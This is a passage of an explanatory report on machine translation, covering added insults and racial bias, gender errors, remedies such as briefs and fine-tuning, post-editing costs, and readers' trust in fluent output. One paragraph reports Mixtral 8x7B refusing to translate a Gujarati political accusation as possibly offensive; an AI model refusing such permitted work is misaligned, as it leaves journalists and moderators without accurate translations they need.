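The rate also varied by category and was highest for nonsense words (3.0%), sexual orientation (1.5%), gender and sex (0.7%), and ability (0.4%). Race and ethnicity was not among these four, but the word "Black" often led to a toxic translation. Costa-jussà and colleagues suggest racist associations with the colour as a possible reason. They also suspect that xenophobia explains the insults that appeared for "foreign-born". That explanation is weaker because "US-born" and "American-born" had the same problem, so the system may have struggled with "-born" itself.

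In Luo and Yoruba, which had some of the highest rates, the flagged word was usually a translation of "worst", from the template "I think [group] are the worst", rather than of the term for the group. Those translations may have made the sentence cruder, but it was already hostile. Across all the languages, though, about three-quarters of the flagged words corresponded to the term for the group.

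A language's general translation quality, as measured by the overlap score chrF, did not predict its rate of insults. The correlation was −0.06.

### False alarms and missed insults

A word list flags words regardless of context, so it can flag words that aren't being used as insults. English "prick" can be an insult for a person or an ordinary word for what a needle does. Lists also miss words, especially in languages where one word has many endings. Costa-jussà and colleagues measured both problems by having native-speaking linguists check every flagged sentence in eight target languages or scripts, plus a sample of unflagged ones.

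| Target language | Flagged sentences | Share of all translations | False alarms | Missed in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 1.11% | 313 (5.9%) | 0 of 255 |
| Basque | 4,802 | 1.02% | 45 (0.9%) | 7 of 279 |
| Spanish | 1,827 | 0.39% | 0 | 0 of 271 |
| Persian | 1,192 | 0.25% | 427 (35.8%) | 0 of 273 |
| French | 898 | 0.19% | 1 (0.1%) | 8 of 276 |
| Catalan | 158 | 0.03% | 0 | 0 of 279 |
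| Chinese (simplified) | 49 | 0.01% | 29 (59.2%) | 0 of 280 |
| Chinese (traditional) | 0 | 0% | – | 2 of 280 |

The lists worked well in Spanish and Catalan, but more than half of the alarms in simplified Chinese were false. A ranking of languages by flagged sentences therefore partly reflects how well each language's word list works.

The last column understates how much the lists missed. The linguists could count a missed insult only if it was another form of a listed word, such as a plural that the list lacked. They had to ignore slurs not listed in any form, however offensive. Even under this rule, they found missed insults in 2.9% of the French sample, about 15 times the share of all French translations that the list had flagged. The sample came from the riskiest kinds of sentences, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the French list may well have missed more insults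 than it found.

The templates were also much more likely to produce these errors than ordinary prose. When the same model translated FLORES-200, a standard test set of formal sentences, the program flagged only 37 sentences across all eight target languages. The linguists confirmed five of them, four in Kinyarwanda and one in simplified Chinese. The 0.36% average is therefore not a reliable estimate of the rate for business documents. The study did not test chat messages or profiles, which are less formal and mention people's identities more often.

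### Mistranslated or invented

Costa-jussà and colleagues also tried to determine how many of the insults were mistranslations of a word in the source and how many were inventions. They used ALTI+, which estimates how much each word of the translation depended on the source and how much on the words the system had already written. Low dependence on the source suggests invention, and the researchers set the boundary at 40%.

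Among toxic words that corresponded to a group term, 45.6% were above the boundary, which points to mistranslation. The other 54.4% look more like inventions. But 45.2% of harmless words were also below the boundary, so the boundary cannot show whether an individual word was mistranslated or invented. The averages were almost identical, at 40.1% for toxic words and 40.7% for harmless ones. The split suggests that both causes exist. The researchers write in an appendix that invention "may play some small role", which is more cautious than their main text.

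They added a second clue, the stability of the translation. A system that understands "chubby" should translate it in much the same way before "parent", "kid" and every other noun. Gini impurity measures how far it fails to do so:

impurity = 1 − the sum of the squared shares of each different translation

If one translation appears every time, the impurity is 1 − 1² = 0. If ten translations each appear a tenth of the time, it is 1 − 10 × 0.1² = 0.9. Costa-jussà and colleagues looked at cases with an impurity above 0.9 and a source dependence below 40%. Toxic translations of the group term made up 0.60% of these cases, compared with 0.30% of the whole set. If these two signs were used to flag toxic translations, more than 99% of the flags would be false alarms, and the researchers present the signs as part of an explanation, not as a detector.

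All these rates come from one NMT model from 2022. Meta released a successor, SeamlessM4T, in August 2023, with a paper that acknowledged the potential for toxic output. According to 404 Media, the paper also showed that the model had much less training data for Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic than for Modern Standard Arabic. Meta would not tell 404 Media whether Instagram used SeamlessM4T.

### Unequal treatment without an insult

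A system can also treat groups differently without using any word on a list of offensive terms. The English word "curious" can mean "inquisitive" or "strange". Suppose a service translates "The Swedish student was curious" into German with *neugierig* ("inquisitive"), but uses *seltsam* ("strange") when the student is Nigerian. As with gender, only a pattern across many such pairs would show bias.

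A translation system can also treat people unequally by getting some names wrong more often than others. The Turkish names Deniz and Yağmur are also the words for "sea" and "rain", so a system might translate them as ordinary nouns. Names that are rare in the training text are more likely to be misspelt or given the wrong gender. To test for this, a checker can put names from several ethnic groups into the same sentences and count how often the system renders each one correctly. The names should be similar in length and have a settled spelling in the target language, or the test may measure spelling conventions instead.

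### Flagging racial bias by keyword

Sayeedi, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent*, tried to detect racial, religious and other bias automatically. They tested open LLMs such as Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B on translation into English. Their program compares each output with a human reference translation in two steps:

1. It looks for a listed keyword that appears in only one of the two versions. It also looks for the name of a person, place or group that appears only in the machine translation.
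2. It converts both versions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculates their similarity, where 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. If the similarity is below 0.75 and the first step found something, it flags the translation as biased.

The racial list has 17 keywords, including "white", "black", "brown", "Asian", "Arab", "Chinese" and "native", and none of the 17 is a slur. If the reference mentions a brown horse and the machine translation has "chestnut" instead, the first step flags possible racial bias.

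Such a program could have missed both of the best-known incidents. It would probably have passed the Instagram translation, because "Palestinian" and "God" also belong in a correct translation and "terrorists" is on none of the lists. In the WeChat message, the first step would have detected that "black" was missing. But a single slur leaves the rest of a sentence unchanged, so the similarity could have stayed above 0.75, and the program would then have cleared the message.

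The program raised 1,902 flags, of which 66 were for racial bias and 24 for religious bias. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with only 9 of the racial flags and 16 of the religious ones. People then checked 1,145 flagged translations of all types and found bias in 313, or 27.3%. That figure overstates the program's accuracy because the sample contained most of the flags that the judge had upheld and less than a third of those it had rejected. People confirmed 35% of the upheld flags and 5% of the rejected ones. Applying these rates to all 1,902 flags suggests that about 20% were right. Sayeedi and colleagues don't report how many of the racial flags people confirmed.

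They also report that the program missed no biased translations, but they based this on a sample of 294 translations that neither the program nor the judge had flagged. Finding none in 294 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1% of biased translations among those not flagged.

A racial flag from this method means that the two versions differ in a listed word or a name and are not very similar overall. That is a reason to read the sentence, but it does not show that the translation insults anyone or that the system treats one group worse than another. Comparisons between languages also need caution. The program raised 220 flags for Gujarati and 46 for German, and Sayeedi and colleagues conclude that bias is more common in translations from underrepresented languages. But only translations that differ a lot from the reference can be flagged, so a language that the models translate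 badly will get more flags even if the mistakes are harmless.

The human reviewers also used a broad idea of bias. They marked a translation from Russian as religiously biased because it called a church a "temple", and one from Kazakh because it had "Jesus" where the reference had "Christ", which lost some of the religious meaning. A believer might object to either change, but both are far milder than a slur, and a single count of "religious bias" does not separate them from slurs.

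Mixtral 8x7B, an LLM, made the opposite error when it refused to translate a Gujarati sentence in which a politician accused members of a rival party of rape, on the grounds that the content might be offensive. Journalists and content moderators need accurate translations of such statements, but a test that counts only added insults would not count the refusal as an error.

### Much less evidence than on gender

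Ikae and Kurpicz-Briki (2024), in *Current State-of-the-Art of Bias Detection and Mitigation in Machine Translation*, reviewed 34 papers involving African and European languages. Most of the papers on social bias concerned gender. The reviewers grouped the papers by aims and methods, and none of the groups was about race, ethnicity or religion. German and Spanish each featured in 14 papers and Yoruba in one, while Amharic, Hausa, Somali and Tigrinya featured in none. Some of the 34 papers dealt with "exposure bias", a mismatch between how a network trains and how it works in use, rather than social bias.

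The review probably understates the amount of research on insults, because its search used the names of particular languages. It omits the study of 164 languages by Costa-jussà and colleagues. Even so, there is much less research on insults than on gender, on which Savoldi and colleagues found 133 papers.

There is less evidence on racial bias than on gender bias, partly because gender is easier to test. In Spanish, a program can read a doctor's gender from a word's ending, and a few hundred sentences will reveal a strong masculine default. A racial slur may appear in a few translations per thousand or in none, and recognising it takes a good word list and a native speaker. An unkind choice between two acceptable words is even harder to detect, because no word ending marks it. With so little evidence, nobody can responsibly quote a rate for the LLMs of 2026 from the 2022 figures, or conclude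 that racial bias is rarer or less harmful than gender bias.

### Testing a service for added insults

An organisation whose texts often mention nationality, ethnicity or religion can run its own test.

1. List the groups and some typical names from those texts, and put each into the same set of sentences.
2. Include mild complaints, such as "The [group] driver is late", as well as neutral statements and praise. WeChat's fault would have escaped a test that used only neutral sentences.
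3. Add input like that of real users, with spelling mistakes, emoji and two languages in one line.
4. Search the translations with a word list. Then have a native speaker read all the flagged ones and a sample of the rest.
5. Compare the translations across groups, and mark any change in tone, any damaged name and any refusal.

Tests need to be large because insults are rare. If a service adds an insult to 0.36% of sentences, a test of 100 sentences will contain none about 70% of the time. A 95% chance of finding at least one requires about 830 sentences, assuming that the errors are independent, but in practice they cluster. In the 2022 study, the word "queer" accounted for 218 of the 897 confirmed insults in French, so time is better spent covering more groups and more kinds of sentences than adding nouns to the same template.

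## Ways to reduce context errors and bias

A user who finds a mistake in gender, tone or reference can start by giving the system a sentence or two of extra context. If that fails, the user can ask for alternatives or neutral wording, change the model, or pay someone to correct the translation.

### Tell the system more

*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, June 2026) tested how much a note about a text's audience and purpose improves LLM translations. In one example, Gemma 3 27B translated "I am glad that you agree" without a note as *Je suis content(e) que vous soyez d'accord*, with the formal *vous*. When the note described a casual, sarcastic message between female friends, the model wrote *Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement*, roughly "Oh great, so you agree after all".

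The main test used 504 English sentences, translated into French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese. Each sentence had a brief of one to three sentences about the setting, audience and tone, which an LLM drafted and a person revised. Another LLM, Gemini 3 Flash, scored how well each translation suited its brief on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the average score without help and the change with each kind of help.

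| Model | No help | Five similar translations | Surrounding paragraph | Brief written by the model | Brief revised by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.6 | +1.2 | −2.3 or +0.3 | +6.5 | +9.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.2 | +1.4 | +0.9 or +1.5 | +8.2 | +10.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3 | not tested | +2.9 or +2.8 | not tested | +10.4 |

(The paragraph column has two figures because the researchers tried two layouts, one with a single marked sentence to translate and one with all the sentences in a numbered list.)

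The paragraph often contained clues to the audience and tone, but the models made little use of these clues until they had to write a brief describing them. A user can do the same by asking an LLM to describe a document's audience and tone, correcting the description, and then requesting the translation. Adding more text is less reliable. In the Korean experiment, raters preferred translations made with five preceding passages to those made with the whole document.

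The scores somewhat overstate the benefit of the briefs, because they measure how well a translation follows instructions that were provided for only some of the translations. Native speakers also rated a sample. Their scores correlated fairly well with the LLM judge's in French (0.82) but less well in Khmer (0.54).

The effect of briefs on accuracy is uncertain. When Gemma 3 27B was given a brief, its French translations scored 2.4 points higher for preserving the meaning if the judge was also given the brief, and 2.3 points lower if it wasn't. The lower score may be because the judge counted intended changes of tone as errors, or because the model strayed from the source. COMET and chrF scores also usually fell, so a company that tested briefs with those metrics alone might wrongly conclude that briefs made the translations worse.

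Briefs helped most with informal text. The average gain for Gemma 3 27B was 16.5 points in conversations but only 2.5 in how-to instructions. Briefs could also cause errors in a small model. Gemma 3 4B produced text in the wrong language, or no translation at all, for 45.5% of the Javanese sentences with a brief and 7.0% without one. Further training on the larger model's translations cut the error rate with a brief to 4.0%.

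### State the form of address and the gender

When a model isn't told whether to use formal or informal address, its choice depends on the kind of text. In the same study, Gemma 3 27B used formal German in 78.0% of sentences from call centres and 10.6% of those from casual chat. In French, the figures were 95.3% and 65.8%. These percentages exclude translations with no word that the test recognises as formal or informal. A company that tries a system on customer service calls therefore can't assume the system will use *Sie* in chat messages.

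Across eight languages, the model used the intended formal or informal form 95.0% of the time when the prompt named it, and 93.1% when the prompt only described the social situation. The researchers had to replace one description, a public forum where two people had just met. They had expected it to produce formal language, but only 7.4% of the German translations were formal. Germans often say *du* to strangers online, so the informal translations may have been more appropriate than the formal ones the researchers expected. Clients who want *Sie* should therefore request it explicitly.

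The researchers also tested sentences in which only the previous sentence revealed a person's gender. The table shows how often Gemma 3 27B used the correct gender, averaged over eight target languages.

| What the model received | Correct gender |
|---|---|
| The sentence alone | 47.0% |
| The sentence with the previous one | 67.5% |
| A brief written by the model | 60.7% |
| An explicit instruction | 72.9% |

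Here the brief written by the model helped less than the text itself, probably because a brief about setting and tone can leave out which people are women. Such a brief should also include each person's gender where it is known.

These percentages come from a stricter score than the test's official one. The official score counts a translation as correct if it contains no word of the wrong gender, so an empty translation gets a perfect score and an untranslated English sentence gets 91% to 100%. The stricter score also requires a word of the right gender. It can be too harsh, as when it counted the date *le 17 mars* as a masculine error because the reference had *du 17 mars*.

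Tran, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Explicit Gender Information Improve Zero-Shot Machine Translation?*, compared two ways of stating gender in a prompt: a tag after the job title, as in "carpenter (female)", and an added instruction, such as "Use the feminine form for 'carpenter'". A separate LLM first identified the gender from the pronoun in the sentence, with 99.3% accuracy. Five LLMs then translated the sentences into German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish.

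The tag raised the COMET quality estimation score in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and language, and the instruction raised it in 14. The largest gain was only 1.3 points. Scores fell by up to 2.8 points when the prompt gave the wrong gender, so giving the wrong gender can be worse than giving none. An LLM judge also preferred the translations made with correct gender information. But Tran and colleagues did not count how many people had the right gender in the translations, so their results are weak evidence for their claim that the prompts consistently reduced gender errors. Tags can also leave the word "female" in the translation, which the researchers used a program to remove.

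For a hospital letter being translated into German, a useful note might read: "This is a letter to an adult patient. Address the patient as *Sie*. Dr Weiss is a woman. We don't know the patient's gender, so avoid wording that implies one. 'The unit' means the infusion pump." A reviewer can also check the translation against each of the last four sentences.

### Show a choice or ask a question

When the text leaves out a fact that the user knows, the service can ask for it or show more than one translation. Google Translate shows paired masculine and feminine versions, and it now also offers alternatives for tone and for idioms such as "It's raining cats and dogs", an example from Sheets. These newer alternatives came first to the mobile app in the United States and India, according to Slator's *Google Updates Translate with AI-Powered Context and Interactive Features* (2026).

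DeepL's Clarify feature looks for ambiguous passages and asks the user about gender, idioms, numbers, dates and specialised terms. The company announced it in March 2025, according to The Star's *DeepL announces interactive translation feature to 'clarify' context* (2025). According to DeepL's *Clarify*, the feature works between English and German, and heise online's *DeepL: New Clarify function asks about ambiguities* reports that it is for paying customers. Danielle Saunders, a research scientist at DeepL, explained that developers had long sidestepped ambiguity because they could not know what the user wanted.

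Both approaches suit a short message. Someone translating "My doctor is late" can quickly pick *meine Ärztin*. In a long report, there are soon too many versions to choose from. Questions are more manageable, but the service has to recognise that "the site manager" on page 2 is the "she" on page 19, or it may ask twice and apply two different answers. The user may not know the answers, and someone who has to answer dozens of questions will probably start clicking without reading. For a long document, it is easier to list the people once, with their genders, and include the list with every part of the text.

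### Avoid gender altogether

Neutral rewriting replaces gendered words with wording that fits anyone. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) tested it on sentences from the European Parliament, with 1,500 for each target language (German, Greek, Italian and Spanish). Half of the sentences stated a gender. Five open LLMs had to label each sentence as gendered or neutral and then translate it accordingly.

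The models usually chose the right label and consistently kept the gender when the source stated it. Neutral translation was much harder. Often, fewer than half of the translations a model labelled neutral actually were. Results were worst for Greek and Italian. Detailed guidelines in the prompt helped, especially with the larger models, so a request for neutral wording works better when it explains how and includes a few examples. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

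Neutral wording is hard to standardise, even for professional translators. When three of them rewrote the same sentences, all three produced the same version only 9% to 15% of the time, depending on the language. Some neutral wordings also change the meaning. For "Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law", one Spanish translator avoided the masculine article by writing *Hay pensionistas que están a favor*, "There are pensioners who are in favour". This is a weaker statement, because it could be true even if most pensioners were against the idea.

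Gender-neutral wording is harder to sustain over several pages. A German translator can replace the word for "commissioner" with *das Kommissionsmitglied*, "the member of the Commission", but the matching pronoun is *es*, "it". That pronoun may be acceptable in one sentence of a formal speech, but it would sound strange throughout a profile. Neutral wording therefore suits notices and forms better than long texts about individuals.

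### Change the model

The simplest change is to switch services after comparing them on the same test sentences. A developer with access to a model's parameters can also fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a small set of chosen examples. If half of the example sentences about engineers use "she" and half use "he", and the translations match, the model can no longer do well in training by translating every engineer as a man. Fine-tuning is cheaper than training a new model, but someone still has to write and check the examples.

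Zahraei and Emami (2025), in *Translate With Care*, tried this for translation into English from languages without "he" and "she". Their dataset has 3,950 short cases in Azerbaijani, Estonian, Finnish, Indonesian, Persian and Turkish. Each case mentions a man and a woman, followed by a pronoun that could refer to either. In some cases, the context shows who is meant. One Indonesian example mentions an astronaut uncle and a chef aunt, then says that "he/she" often prepares food in zero gravity. The correct translation is "he", but GPT-4 and Google Translate both wrote "she". In other cases, the context doesn't show who is meant, as in the Turkish for "Sally and Adam are rivals" followed by *O daha hızlı koşuyor*, "he/she runs faster".

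Researchers fine-tuned mBART-50, a small open NMT model, on 5,430 cases, expanded from 1,810 by varying the sentence structure. It then got 87.6% of the test cases right, compared with 35.4% for GPT-4 and 22.8% for Google Translate. It also did well in Estonian and Azerbaijani, which were not in the fine-tuning data.

Much of that gap comes from the scoring. When the gender was unknown, the correct answer was "one", as in "One runs faster", which the fine-tuned model had learned from its training examples. "They" was marked wrong, partly because it could mean both people. Across the dataset, GPT-4 used "they" in 13% of the cases designed to trigger a stereotype, "he" in 60% and "she" in 22%, so accepting "they" would have narrowed the gap but not closed it. When the context made the gender clear, GPT-4 did slightly better than the fine-tuned model. The comparison used a 2023 version of GPT-4,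 so it doesn't show that a small fine-tuned model would beat the LLMs of late 2026.

The fine-tuning also made mBART-50 worse at ordinary translation. Its COMET score fell in all six languages, and its average BLEU score fell from 0.15 to 0.13 on a scale of 0 to 1. Developers should therefore test general translation quality before and after this kind of fine-tuning.

LLM developers can also train on preferences by showing the model a better and a worse translation of the same sentence. Rescigno and colleagues suggest using their gender annotations to create such pairs, though they haven't tested this. They also warn that biased translations may end up in the training data of later systems and worsen the imbalance.

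### The risk of overcorrection

A model trained or told to avoid gender may remove it where the source states it. A translation of "Dr Weiss finished her shift" would then no longer show that Dr Weiss is a woman, and "The actress thanked her wife" could become a sentence about two people of unknown gender. *GFG -- Gender-Fair Generation* (2024), a set of tests for Italian, sets a sensible rule that models should use neutral language when gender is unknown or irrelevant, but not for people whose gender is known or relevant.

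Overcorrection can affect women more than men, as when the instructions added in *FairTranslate* removed some women's feminine job titles. The models that Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues tested avoided this problem, perhaps because the prompt stated when to use neutral and gendered wording and included two examples of each. A developer who fine-tunes a model should likewise train it on both neutral and gendered cases. Anyone who adds a neutral-wording instruction can test for overcorrection by running the "herself" and "himself" sentences again. If *die Chirurgin*, a female surgeon, becomes *die operierende Person*, "the person operating", the instruction is too broad.

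### Suppress insults while the system is writing

Filtering the training data can remove many of the insults that a model adds to its translations, but the model must then be retrained. *ReSeTOX* (García Gilabert, Escolano and Costa-jussà, 2023) describes a method that intervenes while an existing model is translating. It relies on the numbers that the decoder stores about the words it has already produced, which attention uses when the model chooses the next word.

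1. As the translation grows, a program checks it for insults, using a word list or a trained classifier.
2. If it finds one, it goes back a step and slightly adjusts the stored numbers to reduce this total: 0.2 × the toxicity of the likely next words + 0.8 × the change from the model's original probabilities.
3. The model recalculates the probabilities and ranks its candidate translations again.

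The second part of the total keeps the model from straying from the source to avoid offensive words. The method can only choose among words to which the model already assigns a high probability, so removing an insult doesn't guarantee a correct translation. In one French example, a vulgar word became *puant*, the correct word for "stinky". In a Spanish example, the translation of "dreadlocked grandfathers" contained a vulgar word for breasts, which became *atrevidos* ("daring"), also a mistranslation. In a Catalan example, the insult used to translate "shaggy" was removed, but nothing replaced it, so the translation lost that meaning.

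The researchers tested the method on a small version of NLLB-200, using sentences whose translations had contained added insults. Across 164 languages, it reduced the insults by 57% on average. The researchers used the same word list to guide the method and to count the insults, which could have exaggerated the effect. But toxicity also fell by 59% in six languages when measured with an independent classifier.

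García Gilabert and colleagues report that the method keeps 99.5% of translation quality, but they measured this on ordinary sentences, where the method rarely had anything to correct. In translations that had contained insults, similarity in meaning to the source fell by about 5% in the same six languages. Replacing an insult with the right word should have raised the similarity, so many of the replacements must have lost some meaning. False alarms can also delete harmless text. For example, a French sentence about *Homo erectus* lost its explanation that the name means "upright man".

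The method works better on insults that have no basis in the source text than on words the model has learned to mistranslate. Filtering the training data is more effective for those words. The method's extra checks also slow translation slightly. Deleting listed words would be quicker, but it leaves broken sentences such as *Hola soy un abuelo sin*, "Hello I am a grandfather without".

A checker that uses only the translation may also soften a real insult in a witness statement. Customers of an online service can't install ReSeTOX, so they have to rely on a word list and a native speaker.

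### Have someone correct the translation

Human correction can deal with all these errors, but the amount of work differs depending on whether the translation should refer to a woman or a man. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) measured this difference in *What the Harm?* with 88 participants, who were professional translators or Italian high-school students. The participants corrected Google Translate's output in sets of 250 sentences. Each sentence went to two participants, one who had to make it refer to a woman and one who had to make it refer to a man. The table shows the total editing time for each set and the number of sentences that needed changes.

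| Text and target language | Time, feminine / masculine | Sentences changed, feminine / masculine |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender stated, Italian | 2 h 58 min / 2 h 11 min | 142 / 83 |
| First-person speech, gender unstated, Italian | 2 h 33 min / 1 h 27 min | 226 / 58 |
| Biographies, gender unstated, Italian | 2 h 38 min / 57 min | 243 / 70 |
| Same, Spanish | 2 h 13 min / 1 h 13 min | 242 / 93 |
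| Same, German | 2 h 12 min / 30 min | 228 / 40 |
| Same, Italian, by students | 2 h 8 min / 29 min | 242 / 38 |

On average, the feminine versions took about twice as long to edit as the masculine ones. The study's summary reports four times as many edits, but the averages in its results give a ratio of 3.2. Stating the gender in the source narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The time figures exaggerate the difference for a whole job, because a sentence that needed no changes was counted as taking no time, even though someone had to read it. Every sentence also required a choice of gender, so an ordinary report would show a smaller gap. A woman translating her own CV or biography, however, would be working with similar sentences.

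Savoldi, Papi and colleagues then calculated who would pay for the extra work, using typical rates and an average Italian set of 5,629 words. Some agencies charge by the amount of editing, at 35% of the normal translation rate for correcting fewer than 10 words in a hundred and 40% for correcting 10 to 20. The feminine versions averaged 10.9 edits per hundred words and the masculine ones 4.6, so the buyer would pay €202.63 for the feminine text and €177.30 for the masculine. If the agency charges by the length of the source text, both cost €177.30 and the translator does the extra work unpaid.

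Even the first arrangement pays for little of the extra time, since the price rises by 14% while the recorded time rises by 78%. Two of the three Italian sets needed only about eight edits per hundred words in the feminine. If the agency billed these sets separately, their feminine versions would cost the same as the masculine ones, and the translator would again be unpaid for the extra time. Low pay may also encourage translators to leave mistakes uncorrected.

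A buyer can't predict this cost from an automatic bias score. The difference in BLEU between feminine and masculine versions had a correlation of only −0.19 with the difference in edits. Timing a translator on about thirty sentences of each kind would give a better estimate, and paying by the hour would avoid shifting the cost to the translator. Telling an LLM the person's gender beforehand might prevent many edits, but the study didn't test that. The section on deciding when a person must check covers texts that need human correction whatever the cost.

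### Which remedy to try first

A user can try the first remedy in each row without retraining a model. The last column gives the side effect or remaining error to look for.

| Error | First remedy to try | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A pronoun refers to the wrong person or thing | Include the preceding passages and state who or what the pronoun means | Later pronouns for the same person or thing |
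| A name or term changes | Supply a glossary with one translation for each | Endings that don't fit the sentence |
| An idiom or slang term comes out word for word | Give its plain meaning in the prompt | Places where the same words are literal |
| The tone or form of address is wrong | Describe the reader and name the form, such as *Sie* | Switches between forms later in the text |
| The system adds a gender, and the user can find out the right one | State the person's gender in the prompt | Other people who took on the same gender |
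| The system adds a gender that nobody can know | Ask for neutral wording or both forms, with an example | Changes of meaning, and stated genders that disappeared |
| The system changes a stated gender | Repeat the gender next to the job title | Tags such as "(female)" left in the translation |
| The translation adds an insult | Withhold it, and have a native speaker correct it against the source | The same phrase elsewhere in the text |

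## When readers take a machine translation for original writing

A reader who knows only the target language can judge whether a translation is grammatical, consistent and plausible, but not whether it matches the source. Because translation systems choose likely words, a wrong translation can read as naturally as a right one.

Carol Bereuter, who translates medical texts, found an AI translation that rendered the Greek letter μ ("micro") as "milli". That error would change a dose of 50 micrograms to 50 milligrams, a thousand times as much, and only someone who knew the drug would find the sentence odd. According to *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish news article, Bereuter finds such errors much harder to spot now that AI translations sound natural. A legal translator in the same article found that AI had translated the French phrase *Madame X, épouse Y*,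 which identifies X as the wife of Y, as X marrying Y.

It is just as hard to notice when a translation adds a gender. An English reader who sees "he" in a profile translated from Turkish has no reason to suspect that the original did not specify a gender.

### Whether readers can tell who translated a novel

In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) tested 15 avid readers on 15 recent novels translated into English from French, Polish and Japanese. Each novel had a published human translation and a machine translation, which AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had drafted, reviewed and revised. Each reader read about 8,000 words of both versions of two novels.

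After finishing each version, the readers guessed whether a person or a machine had translated it, and they were right 34 times out of 60. After reading both versions of a novel, they picked out the machine translation in 17 of 30 cases. Random guessing would be right about half the time. With only 60 guesses, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 69%, so readers may have some slight ability. Their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. When comparing the two versions, they felt very or extremely confident about 20 of their guesses, and 8 of those were wrong.

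The readers did notice differences in quality. They preferred the human translation in 19 of the 30 comparisons, and in 522 of 772 side-by-side comparisons of shorter passages. But they tended to assume that a person had translated whichever version they preferred. They believed this in 28 of the 30 comparisons, including all 11 where they preferred the machine translation.

Some readers relied on popular beliefs about AI, such as that it uses a lot of dashes or avoids swearing. Readers who guessed wrong gave these reasons at least as often as those who guessed right. Strange paragraph breaks and word-for-word translations were better clues.

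LLMs write English especially well and the agents revised their work several times, which made the machine translation harder to recognise. A quick translation into a language with less training data would probably be easier to spot. But the readers knew that one version came from a machine and were looking for it, unlike most people reading a website or a product manual.

### How fluency affects trust

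Readers who know that a machine translated a text may still trust it for the wrong reasons. In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) showed 89 people in the United States five machine translations of news passages. After each one, participants rated how much they trusted the translation and the system, then saw a human translation of the same passage and could change their ratings.

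The fourth translation was good for 29 people, clumsy for 32, and fluent but misleading for 28. The clumsy translation reduced average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31, although trust recovered after one more good translation. The misleading one reduced it by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw a good translation. Participants' trust in the misleading translation did not clearly change even after they saw the human version, which had a different meaning (3.00 before, 3.11 afterwards).

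This was a pilot study with one example of each kind of error. The researchers did not check whether participants had understood the human translation well enough to notice the contradiction. A group of 28 is also too small to rule out a moderate loss of trust.

A larger experiment suggests that people can overlook missing content even when they can read the source. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) told 306 participants, nearly all native English speakers, that a system had translated English texts into Chinese and back. The researchers had actually prepared the English output in advance. One version was an LLM's easy-to-read paraphrase. In the other, a researcher had restored content that the paraphrase had simplified or left out. Participants saw the source and output together and rated the translation's quality from 1 to 7.

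For simple stories, they rated the more faithful version 0.58 points higher. For passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, the difference was only 0.02 points, although the easy version had lost much more. On a scale where 1 means the same words, its overlap with the important words of the source was 0.14, compared with 0.45 for the faithful version.

The results come from just four texts, and the difficult ones also differed from the simple ones in genre and period. The researchers tested the two kinds of output at different times, so the groups may not have been fully comparable. Still, these participants had the original in front of them in their own language, which gave them much more information than someone has when reading a contract translated from Korean.

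*Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (2022) points out that users may not know a service is worse in some languages and may not lower their trust when they switch to one of them. Someone who has had good results with French may therefore rely on the same service just as much for Khmer.

### What automatic detectors catch

Software can detect machine translation better than the readers of the novels did, but its success depends heavily on the text and on the system that translated it. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen, November 2026) compared two kinds of detector. General LLMs had to label a sentence as a human or machine translation. Classifiers, which are smaller networks built only for this task, were trained on 110,000 labelled examples of EU legislation. Neither kind of detector received the source text.

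The machine translations came from seven systems. The classifiers had been trained on output from four of these, but not on output from the other three, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows the share of English machine translations that each detector identified. The LLM rows cover single sentences from all seven systems, and the classifier rows cover longer passages from the three systems not used in training.

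| Detector | EU legislation | Health information | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 23% | 16% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 17% | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 20% | 15% | 14% |
| mDeBERTa (classifier) | 85% | 75% | 65% |
| XLM-R (classifier) | 54% | 93% | 92% |

The LLMs correctly labelled 68% to 90% of the human translations in these sets, largely because they labelled most sentences as human. They did better in Spanish, where they identified 56% to 60% of the machine translations. Giving them six labelled examples did not reliably help. With those examples, they identified about 45% of the worst machine translations and 16% of the best, so they were mostly detecting poor quality.

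The classifiers usually did better on passages of a few sentences than on single sentences. For English health information, XLM-R's average accuracy on human and machine translations rose from 51%, about the same as guessing, to 86%. But for English legislation it fell from 71% to 66%. Both classifiers also detected fewer translations from new systems than from those they had trained on, which is a problem when new systems appear every few months.

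A detector can catch most machine translations and still wrongly flag many human passages. XLM-R caught about 96% of the machine-translated health passages, so an average accuracy of 86% implies that it wrongly flagged about 24% of the human ones. Suppose an editor runs it on 1,000 similar passages, 100 of which are machine translations. It would flag about 96 of the translations and about 220 of the other 900 passages. Fewer than a third of its flags would be right, so a flag would be poor evidence for accusing a translator of using a machine.

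The study compared machine translations with human translations, so the results may not hold for text originally written in the language. Post-edited text is also hard to label because it can resemble machine translation even after a person has corrected it. A correct label doesn't show whether the translation is accurate.

### Two searches, an arrest and a subtitle service

People can misunderstand each other even when they all know a machine is translating. The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), a blog post by an interpreter, describes two police searches in the United States where this happened.

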